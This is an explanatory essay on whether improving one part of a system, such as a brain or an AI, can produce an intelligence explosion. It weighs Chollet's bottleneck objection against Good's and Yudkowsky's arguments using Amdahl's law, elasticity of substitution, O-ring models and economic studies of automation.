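# Whether improving one part of an intelligent system can produce exponential gains

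## The claim that a better brain only moves the bottleneck

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable at an accelerating pace because AI systems build better AI systems. The usual argument is that a machine that is good at designing machines can design a better one, which can design a better one still. One objection is that a large system has many interdependent parts, and at any moment one of them, the bottleneck, limits what the whole can achieve. Improving that part makes another part the bottleneck, so a better brain, natural or artificial, may add much less than its quality suggests.

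François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras and was then working at Google, made this objection on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*, 14 September 2019). He said that intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and is not a property of the brain alone. He argued that nobody can tweak one part of that system and expect intelligence to "explode exponentially", because with each improvement "there's a new bottleneck that arises". As his first evidence, he offered his view that very clever people's achievements are not limited by their brains.

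Chollet did not offer this as a proof. He conceded that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but he denied that it typically ends in an explosion. He imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. It would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would hold it to some top speed. Without air, another limit would apply, perhaps the speed of light.

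Chollet had argued the case at greater length in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not raise the throughput of the line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has defended the idea of an intelligence explosion since the 1990s, quoted much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

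A component is a part of a larger system that someone could improve separately, such as a brain, an AI model, a chip supply or a laboratory. Capability is what the whole system can get done, and the bottleneck is the component that currently limits it. Chollet defines intelligence as a property of the whole system, like capability. That makes part of his case true by definition, because nobody can then raise intelligence without limit "in the brain". But how much capability rises when the brain gets better is a factual question that a definition can't settle.

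### Good's argument

The reasoning that Chollet was attacking goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" will "clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design an even better one. Good (1965) gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

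Everything up to the better machines follows almost from the definition. The explosion does not, and it takes two more premises to get there.

One premise of Good's argument is that design talent limits progress in machines. If a new design has to wait for a chip factory or a six-month experiment, a better designer has to wait too. Chollet rejected the premise, writing in a passage that MIRI reproduces that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky called that claim startling. Chollet also argued that civilisation builds AI, through its books, computers and institutions, and that no individual could. Good compared his machine with "any man", so it might outdo every individual researcher and still be one contributor among thousands. But Good's definition doesn't limit the number of such machines.

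The other missing premise is that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a version of it in 2010, according to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That is a strong assumption, and economists who model the process do not take it for granted. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck interrupts the feedback.

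### Three claims that travel together

Chollet's objection contains three separate claims:

- (a) Improving one component shifts the limit to another component.
- (b) The total gain from improving one component therefore has a ceiling.
- (c) Repeated self-improvement therefore cannot compound.

He held all three claims. He described the shifting limit in the interview. In the essay he added the ceiling, writing that the surrounding economy and culture put "a hard limit on the maximum potential usefulness of software". He also made the claim about compounding there, writing that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". Many readers will readily accept the shifting limit, since anyone who has worked in an organisation has seen it happen. The problem is that its credibility tends to carry over to the other two claims.

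Whether a shifting bottleneck puts a ceiling on output depends on how well one component can replace another. Suppose a factory's belt moves 100 boxes an hour and its packing station can handle 5,000. Speeding up the belt can raise output fiftyfold before packing becomes the bottleneck. Output then stops rising, but only because packing capacity is fixed and a faster belt can't pack boxes. If either condition changed, the ceiling might disappear. Suppose instead that a warehouse's robots can partly replace its scarce human staff, so that output grows with the square root of the number of robots. A hundred times as many robots then yield ten times the output. The shortage of staff limits output more and more, but output keeps rising as robots are added.

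Even where a ceiling exists, the fact that the bottleneck moves does not show how high that ceiling is. Chollet's example of an accelerating device counts against him here, because the device's ceiling, the speed of light, is about a million times the speed of an airliner.

The inference that a ceiling prevents compounding is even weaker. The ceiling on what one component can contribute is fixed only if the other components don't change. But an AI system that gets better at research can work on chip designs, laboratory methods or whatever else has become the bottleneck, as well as on its own algorithms. If it succeeds, the ceiling rises between rounds of improvement. Even if it fails, there may be room for many doublings before the ceiling matters.

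Self-improvement can also fail to compound even without a ceiling, which helps Chollet's case. If each round adds a little less than the one before, capability may keep rising indefinitely without taking off. Whether improvement compounds depends on how the gain from each round compares with the rising difficulty of the next, and we can't determine that from a list of bottlenecks.

### Linear, exponential and faster than exponential

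A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each period, and linearly when it gains the same amount. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising. Exponential growth can be slow, as with money earning one percent interest, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast".

The numbers below are invented, and every column starts at 1. The linear column adds 1 each period, and the exponential column doubles. In the faster-than-exponential column, the multiplier starts at two and rises by one each period. The last column almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 1,000.

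| Period | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 | 506 |

After five periods, the column with a ceiling has reached 31 and the exponential column 32. By the tenth, the first is about half the second. Chollet calls this S-shaped growth "sigmoidal" in his essay, and he listed it with linear growth as what self-improving systems show in practice. But an S-curve compounds for most of its climb, so someone with only the figures up to period five could not tell whether growth had a ceiling.

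One equation covers most of the cases. Capability, *A*, increases at a rate of *k* × *A*^*r*, where *k* is a constant and the exponent *r* measures how strongly current capability contributes to further gains. When *r* = 0, capability has no effect on the pace and growth is linear. When *r* = 1, growth is exponential. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential; at *r* = ½, for instance, capability grows roughly with the square of time. When *r* is above 1, capability approaches infinity within a finite time.

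Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the percentage keeps rising, but the measure is still finite on every future date. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time, which few if any researchers expect to happen literally. The looser meaning, rapid and accelerating growth that comes from AI's own work on AI, is closer to what Good and Chollet were arguing about.

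The shape of the curve is also a poor guide to how much change people would live through. If AI made AI research ten times faster but didn't otherwise change the curve, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

### Why the label depends on the scale

The same improvement in a chess program can look linear, exponential or levelling off, depending on how it is measured. Players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger side. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, reaching 10 to 1 after four years, 100 to 1 after eight and 1,000 to 1 after twelve. Its percentage score against that opponent levels off, rising from 50 to about 91, 99 and 99.9 in those same years. An Elo rating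 is in essence the logarithm of a player's strength, and taking a logarithm turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a general problem for measuring AI, where nobody has agreed on the natural scale for intelligence or on whether there is one. The problem also affects the disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet called scientific progress linear, citing work in which experts rated the significance of past discoveries. He set aside counts of papers and patents, which grow much faster, because he thought they measured the resources that science consumes. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially. Both could be right about their own measure. Ratings of significance have no fixed unit, and if they behave like Elo points, a steady stream of "equally significant" discoveries might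 go with exponential growth in what people can do.

Some facts do stay the same when the scale changes. Switching to logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but a quantity that goes to infinity at a finite date will still do so on a logarithmic scale. Other conversions can remove the infinity. For example, when a system's average time between failures goes to infinity, its success rate only reaches 100 percent. The year in which a program first beats the world champion is the same whether its strength is measured in Elo points or in odds, which is a reason to prefer questions about when a system will manage some definite task over questions about whether its progress is "exponential".

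### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes a different confusion because people use it in several senses. A note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, shares two authors with the economics paper and distinguishes three uses. Some writers apply the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, others only when the feedback is strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. Cunningham's survey quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, separating a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their productivity.

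*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate fundamentally different ambitions. A program that revises its own answer does something far more modest than one that conducts AI research.

For the question of bottlenecks, it is best to define recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then help more. People may still do most of the work, and growth may speed up, hold steady or fizzle out. A narrower definition that required acceleration would settle the dispute by definition. Under the broad one, Chollet can accept that the process is real, as he did, and still deny that growth will be explosive.

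*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a process in which small improvements either grow or die away over successive development cycles. In that model, progress can be rapid even without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. A year of fast AI progress is therefore not evidence against Chollet's argument until someone has worked out how much of it came from AI's own contribution rather than from extra chips and researchers.

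## How much a system gains when one part improves

If someone improves one component of a system once, and the improvement doesn't feed back into anything, the gain depends on how much of the system's work that component does and how well it can substitute for the others. Computer engineers worked out the simplest case in the 1960s, when they had to choose between building one faster processor and joining many together.

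### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one hour. A new machine does part of the work *N* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. If the first part used to take a share *p* of the hour and the rest took a share *s* = 1 − *p*, the job now lasts *s* + *p*/*N* hours. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup:

Speedup = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*)

If 90 percent of a one-hour job runs 10 times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. As the speedup *N* grows, the time for the improved part, *p*/*N*, shrinks towards zero, but the time for the rest, *s*, stays at 0.1. The job can therefore never run more than 1/*s* = 10 times faster. The returns also fall off quickly. A second tenfold improvement in the same part brings the total speedup to 9.2, and a third brings it to 9.9.

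Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued for it without equations in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. He estimated that "housekeeping", the work of managing data, made up 40 percent of the instructions computers executed, and that most of it had to happen in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. Housekeeping alone would limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

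This is a quantitative version of Chollet's conveyor belt argument. But Amdahl was arguing about where to put effort, and he did not think that computers were about to stop improving. In the same paper, he observed that designers had overcome one obstacle after another.

### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Sequential work made up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of these programs, so Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. But Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

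The difference comes from the size of the job, which Amdahl's formula holds fixed. People who get a more powerful machine usually give it more to do, such as simulating a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long for the answer as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, but sequential work such as loading the program does not, so the sequential share shrinks. Gustafson compared his running times with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If the sequential part takes a share *s′* of the time on the *fast* machine, the speedup is *s′* + (1 − *s′*) × *N*. With *s′* at 10 percent and *N* at 10, the speedup is 9.1, and it keeps rising as *N* rises.

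Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas give the same speedup when the sequential share is measured correctly for each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives an example with ten processors in which sequential work takes 60 percent of the time on the parallel machine. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6, while putting the same 60 percent into Amdahl's gives only 1.6. But Amdahl's formula needs the sequential share of the time on a single processor. There the parallel work would take ten times as long, so the sequential work would take only 13 percent of the total. With 13 percent, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6.

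The disagreement is therefore about whether people use a faster system to finish the same job sooner or to do a larger one. Those who want the same job done sooner soon reach Amdahl's limit, while those who can use a larger job may not. Gustafson's figures have a weakness as a guide to capability, because they measure the amount of computation, not its value. A simulation with a thousand times as many grid points is not a thousand times as useful to an engineer designing a beam.

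### How easily one input replaces another

Both laws assume that the fast part cannot take over any of the slow part's work. Economists relax that assumption with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs with equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½ *X*₁^ρ + ½ *X*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution is written σ (sigma). When one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other, a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio in which it uses them by about σ percent. At σ = 0 the firm can't change the ratio, and output equals the smaller of the two inputs. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *X*₁ × *X*₂. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

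In the table below, both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The second input then stays at 1 while the first rises.

| σ | Output when the first input rises 100-fold | Output as the first input rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

Output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. Then ρ is negative, so *X*₁^ρ shrinks towards zero as *X*₁ grows, and the scarce input alone determines the limit on output. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so *X*₁^ρ grows without limit and so does output. When σ is exactly 1, output also has no ceiling, but each doubling of it requires quadrupling the first input.

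The row for 0.9 shows that the dividing line should not be given too much weight. Output has a ceiling, but it is 512 times the starting output, and a hundredfold improvement gives three-quarters of what it would give at σ = 1. For most practical purposes, such a system behaves as though it had no ceiling.

Amdahl's law is the special case of the CES formula in which σ is 0.5, the inputs are speeds, and the weights are shares of the original running time.

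Measuring the effect of a small improvement gives almost no information about σ, so it cannot show what a very large improvement would do. In every row except the first, raising the first input by 1 percent raises output by about half a percent, because the elasticity of output starts at one half. After the hundredfold rise, the elasticity is about 0.01 where σ is 0.5, one half where σ is 1, and about 0.9 where σ is 2.

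A component can be a bottleneck without setting a ceiling on output, like the scarce staff in the robot warehouse. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates a formal definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo that allows for this. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the extra output from a little more of it. By this definition, the fixed input in the table is a bottleneck at σ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Output stops at 2 when σ = 0.5. At the two higher values output never stops rising, but the extra output from a little more of the fixed input also grows without limit.

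### When the qualities of the parts multiply

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made the O-rings, a set of rubber seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this kind of dependence. Making a product takes *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of each one is the share of the product's maximum value that survives it. A worker with a *q* of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruin the product the other 5 percent. With capital held fixed, expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

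*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The parts in Kremer's model are highly interdependent, since a zero on any task makes the whole product worthless. But improving one part has a very different effect than it does in Amdahl's law. Suppose the quality of one task out of ten rises from 0.8 to a perfect 1. If the other nine are at 0.8, output rises from 11 to 13 percent of its maximum. If they are at 0.99, it rises from 73 to 91 percent, a gain nearly seven times as large. Improving one part raises output more when the others are good, which is why Kremer's firms end up hiring workers of similar skill.

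Both gains are 25 percent in proportional terms. When one part improves by a quarter, the whole system improves by a quarter, however good or bad the other parts are. The parts of a system can therefore be interdependent without any of them being a bottleneck.

Quality can't exceed 1 in this model, so perfecting a single task that is already at 0.8 adds at most 25 percent to output. The large gains come from improving many tasks together. In a process with 100 tasks, raising every quality from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts output from 37 to 90 percent of the maximum. Kremer used this effect to explain how small differences in skill could produce huge differences in income between countries. The gain from improving one part therefore depends on what counts as "one part". If a single brain performs all 100 tasks, an improvement in it affects all 100 qualities.

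Kremer also assumed that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. But in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Garett Jones distinguishes jobs where skills multiply in Kremer's way from "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Most large organisations presumably contain both kinds.

The gain also depends on how the time freed by an improvement is used. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, and it can raise the worker's income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Amdahl's formula omits this effect because it holds the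 speed of the slow part fixed.

The order of the work can also affect the gain. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs as sequences of steps. In this model, the gain from automation depends on how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are next to one another. Better AI does not always raise the return, which can dip before it rises, as productivity sometimes does after a new technology arrives. Part of the model fits the paper's data, in which AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

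### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has spent much of two decades on the version of the problem in which σ is below 1. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (2008), he uses the example of setting up a sock factory in China. The factory needs thread, knitting machines, healthy workers, electricity, security against theft, export licences, buyers and someone to run the accounts. A problem with any one of these, such as a licensing problem that leaves the socks in a warehouse, can sharply reduce output, and a surplus of another does little to help.

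Jones wanted to explain why income per person in the richest countries was more than 50 times that in the poorest. His answer combined weak links with two other effects. One is that buyers switch easily between finished goods, so GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. The other is a multiplier, because industries supply one another. For example, poor electricity supply holds back construction, which makes it harder to build dams for electricity. Firms spend about half their revenue on goods from other firms, so the multiplier doubles the impact of any general improvement in productivity. Investment in capital brings the total to about three times. Even so, complementarity means that a poor country typically has no "magic bullet", a single reform that would make it rich. Jones added that fixing the *last* bottleneck can nevertheless have large effects,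 which may help to explain growth miracles.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

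The full model is in a draft by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, dated 29 March. Production consists of many tasks. Either a person or a machine can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, so people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. The tasks themselves are strong complements, with σ set at 0.3. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *c* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

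(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *c*), which is Amdahl's ceiling. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a larger change, in which machines become infinitely good at half of everything that workers now do, which is a third of GDP. They put the gain at 18 percent, although the formula gives closer to 19.

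These results depend heavily on σ, and more so as the automated share grows. The table below gives the factor by which output rises.

| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software, but for a technology that could do 95 percent of the economy's work, it determines whether the predicted rise in income is large but ordinary or unprecedented.

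The case for a σ of 0.3 rests partly on published estimates for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many studies that arrives at 0.3, and newer papers with figures between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all of these as upper limits on σ between tasks, because a firm that gets more capital can also move machines into new tasks. They also look at the share of US business income going to information technology, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite enormous growth in computing power. A σ below 1 would produce that fall, but it would produce the earlier rise only if computers were also spreading to new tasks at the time, so this evidence is only suggestive.

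### How much the weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti find that automation matters despite the one-off gain of only 18 percent. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, growth in productivity (output after allowing for the amount of capital and labour) up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Most of the growth came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks, because making machines better at a fixed set of tasks soon brought little further gain.

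They then simulate a future in which new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks are research. If machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the second case, the weak links delay an explosion by decades but do not prevent one. This differs considerably from Chollet's conclusion.

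None of these figures is firm. The draft warns that its numbers may change, and they already have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate for private business as a whole of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

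Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), agrees with Jones about the near term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to economists seeing weak links as a serious constraint. But several of the objections are about how quickly the weak links will disappear, not about the formula. The blog Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects earlier automation than he does.

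Some economists have built the same objection into a model. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) show that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason why automation might keep advancing. When tasks are complements in that model, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, because the scarcity that makes them bottlenecks also makes them worth investing in, and the range of automated tasks keeps widening.

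These objections do not change the static result. If the formula and the estimates of σ are right, infinite software would still add about 2 percent or less to GDP with everything else unchanged. The critics doubt that everything else would stay unchanged for long.

### Which formula fits, and for how long

Chollet's description of intelligence as the joint product of brain, body and environment is compatible with every formula above. It fits σ = 0, where a better brain adds nothing, σ = 2, where a hundredfold improvement yields thirty times the output, and Kremer's multiplication. Choosing between them requires evidence about the particular system. Tracking a component's share of the total cost as it becomes cheaper and more plentiful can help, provided it keeps doing the same work. If the share falls, σ is below 1. If it holds steady, σ is about 1, and if it grows, σ is above 1.

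Economists estimate σ from modest differences in prices and quantities, so even a good estimate has a limited range. The CES formula assumes that the same σ holds for a hundredfold change or an infinite one. But people may use up the easy substitutions first, in which case σ would fall as the imbalance grew.

Substitution can also become easier over time, because people look for substitutes when something is scarce. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling the soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Tilling is still a necessary complement to planting and harvesting, but machinery can now replace the labour in it. In their model, too, capital and labour are easier to substitute once firms have had time to change which tasks machines perform. An estimate taken over a year or two may therefore understate how much substitution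 is possible over twenty.

How much a system gains from improving one part depends on whether anyone can find a substitute for whatever is scarce, and how soon. A laboratory short of programmers may be able to use AI models instead within months, while one short of chips has to rely on better algorithms until somebody builds another factory. For AI laboratories, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power is still in dispute.

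## Whether brains or surroundings limit what humans achieve

Chollet wrote in a 2017 essay that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". If he is right, a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. He drew most of his evidence from people and animals. MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to the essay.

If Chollet's claim is right, people with better brains should do hardly any better than others in similar surroundings, but people in better surroundings should do much better than others with similar brains. Researchers' data support the second prediction much more than the first. Chollet's essay starts instead with a theorem and two cases from biology.

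### The no-free-lunch theorem

The essay denies that "general" intelligence exists and cites the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a well-known version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They showed that all search methods, including random choice, do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, suppose two people have seen two coin flips and must guess the third. One always guesses that the last result will repeat, and the other that it will change. Three flips can come out in eight ways, and each guesser is right in four of them. If all eight are equally likely, neither strategy is better. Chollet concluded that a problem-solving method can only be good at a specific problem. He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human.

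Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that the world contains all possible problems in equal measure. Someone who thought every sequence of coin flips equally likely would still put the chance of heads at 50 percent after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better by using past flips to estimate the chance of heads. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the estimate is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about 67 percent. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, whereas a fixed estimate of 73 percent suits only one. People are more general still, because they would soon notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only put the chance of heads at about a third.

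So some methods work in far more of the environments that actually occur than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general possible. But greater generality doesn't always help. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, however clever they are, and some important problems may be like that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. This is a better argument for Chollet's conclusion than the theorem is, although it has to be made separately for each kind of problem.

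### Octopus bodies and children without culture

Chollet asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations about hands, mouths and eyes on a moving head. He inferred that intelligence can grow only if mind, body and environment develop together.

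Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement may well be narrow, since evolution never put people into random bodies. But people can learn in other ways. They drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and they could steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console or train software to do it. He also argued that Chollet had confused needing some experience to master a new situation, which is true of any mind, with needing a lot. An AI system might take three days to learn to use an octopus's body, but it is hard to see why that would matter.

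Chollet's other biological case was children who grow up in the wild, who he said do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language once they return to society. Yudkowsky compared this to vision. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light in childhood, yet it contains a great deal of inherited machinery for seeing. Light was reliably present as the brain evolved, so evolution never had to produce one that could develop without it. Similarly, children's need for other people does not show how much of their intelligence comes from other people, or that an engineer could not build it in. The cases are also poor evidence because there are few of them, nobody could control the conditions, and some parents may have abandoned children who already had disabilities.

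Psychologists have tried the reverse experiment, with human surroundings and a different brain. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's group at Columbia University raised a young chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace and colleagues (1979) reported that Nim learned 125 signs but did not combine them into sentences, and that he often copied what his teachers had just signed. A chimpanzee raised in human culture falls far short of ordinary human ability, as does a person raised without it. Because ordinary ability requires both a human brain and human culture, neither case can show which one limits people who have both.

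### Chimpanzees and accumulated culture

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger system, and even the cleverest do not build rockets, yet humans, their relatives, have walked on the Moon. He asks anyone who argues that context limits intelligence to explain why the same argument would not have ruled out humans. Chollet's more sweeping statements do not provide a good explanation. If being part of a larger system were enough to prevent a large gain from a better brain, it should have prevented the one that separates humans from chimpanzees.

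Better brains may not deserve most of the credit. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture, the tools and know-how that each generation inherits and adds to, and that individuals are not clever enough to recreate it. One of his examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became stuck in the Arctic ice in the 1840s. All its members died, even though they had good equipment and years to work out how to live in a region where Inuit families raised children.

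Henrich also cites a comparison by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. The children did far better on social tasks, including learning a solution by watching someone else. These results suggest that the human advantage begins with learning from others, but the study didn't test human adults, who may reason better than chimpanzees.

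One of Yudkowsky's examples fits Henrich's account better than his own. He says that someone from 1517 could not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house, because it depends on laws of physics that nobody then knew. People learned those laws within 500 years, while human brains barely changed.

In both Henrich's and Yudkowsky's accounts, brains and their surroundings made each other more useful. Henrich argues that a growing stock of know-how made it more valuable to be good at learning, which favoured larger brains, which could in turn sustain more know-how. Yudkowsky draws on the fossil record. He argues that because large brains have drawbacks, they should keep growing over millions of years only if the benefit of extra brain size is rising, and he attributes that rise to better mental "software".

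### Coupled systems and extended minds

Chollet's picture of brain, body and environment as one system has a respectable history in cognitive science. Randall Beer (1995) gave it a mathematical form in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*. He described an agent and its environment with two linked equations:

Rate of change of the agent's state = *A*(agent's state, *S*(environment's state))

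Rate of change of the environment's state = *E*(environment's state, *M*(agent's state))

The function *S* stands for the senses, through which the environment affects the agent, and *M* for movement, through which the agent affects the environment. Because each equation contains the other system's state, behaviour is a property of the agent and environment together, and nobody can work out what the agent will do from *A* alone.

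The equations do not show how much behaviour would improve if someone improved *A*. In Beer's main example, a computer searched for neural networks that could make a simulated six-legged insect walk. The insect's body stayed the same throughout and set a top speed, as Chollet would expect, but improving the network alone took the insect from standing still to walking well.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) went further in *The Extended Mind*, arguing that part of a person's mind can lie outside the head. They imagine two people on their way to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it counts as one of his beliefs. They also note that players of the video game Tetris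 can rotate a falling shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds.

Chollet makes a similar point when he writes that people "are our tools". But if he is right, an AI system's files, search engine and programming tools would also be parts of its mind, and improving them would improve its intelligence. Yudkowsky asks why this should slow down an AI system that has a fast, permanent connection to its own tools. The question can't be answered from the extended-mind thesis, which concerns where thinking takes place and has no implications for how fast the whole system can grow.

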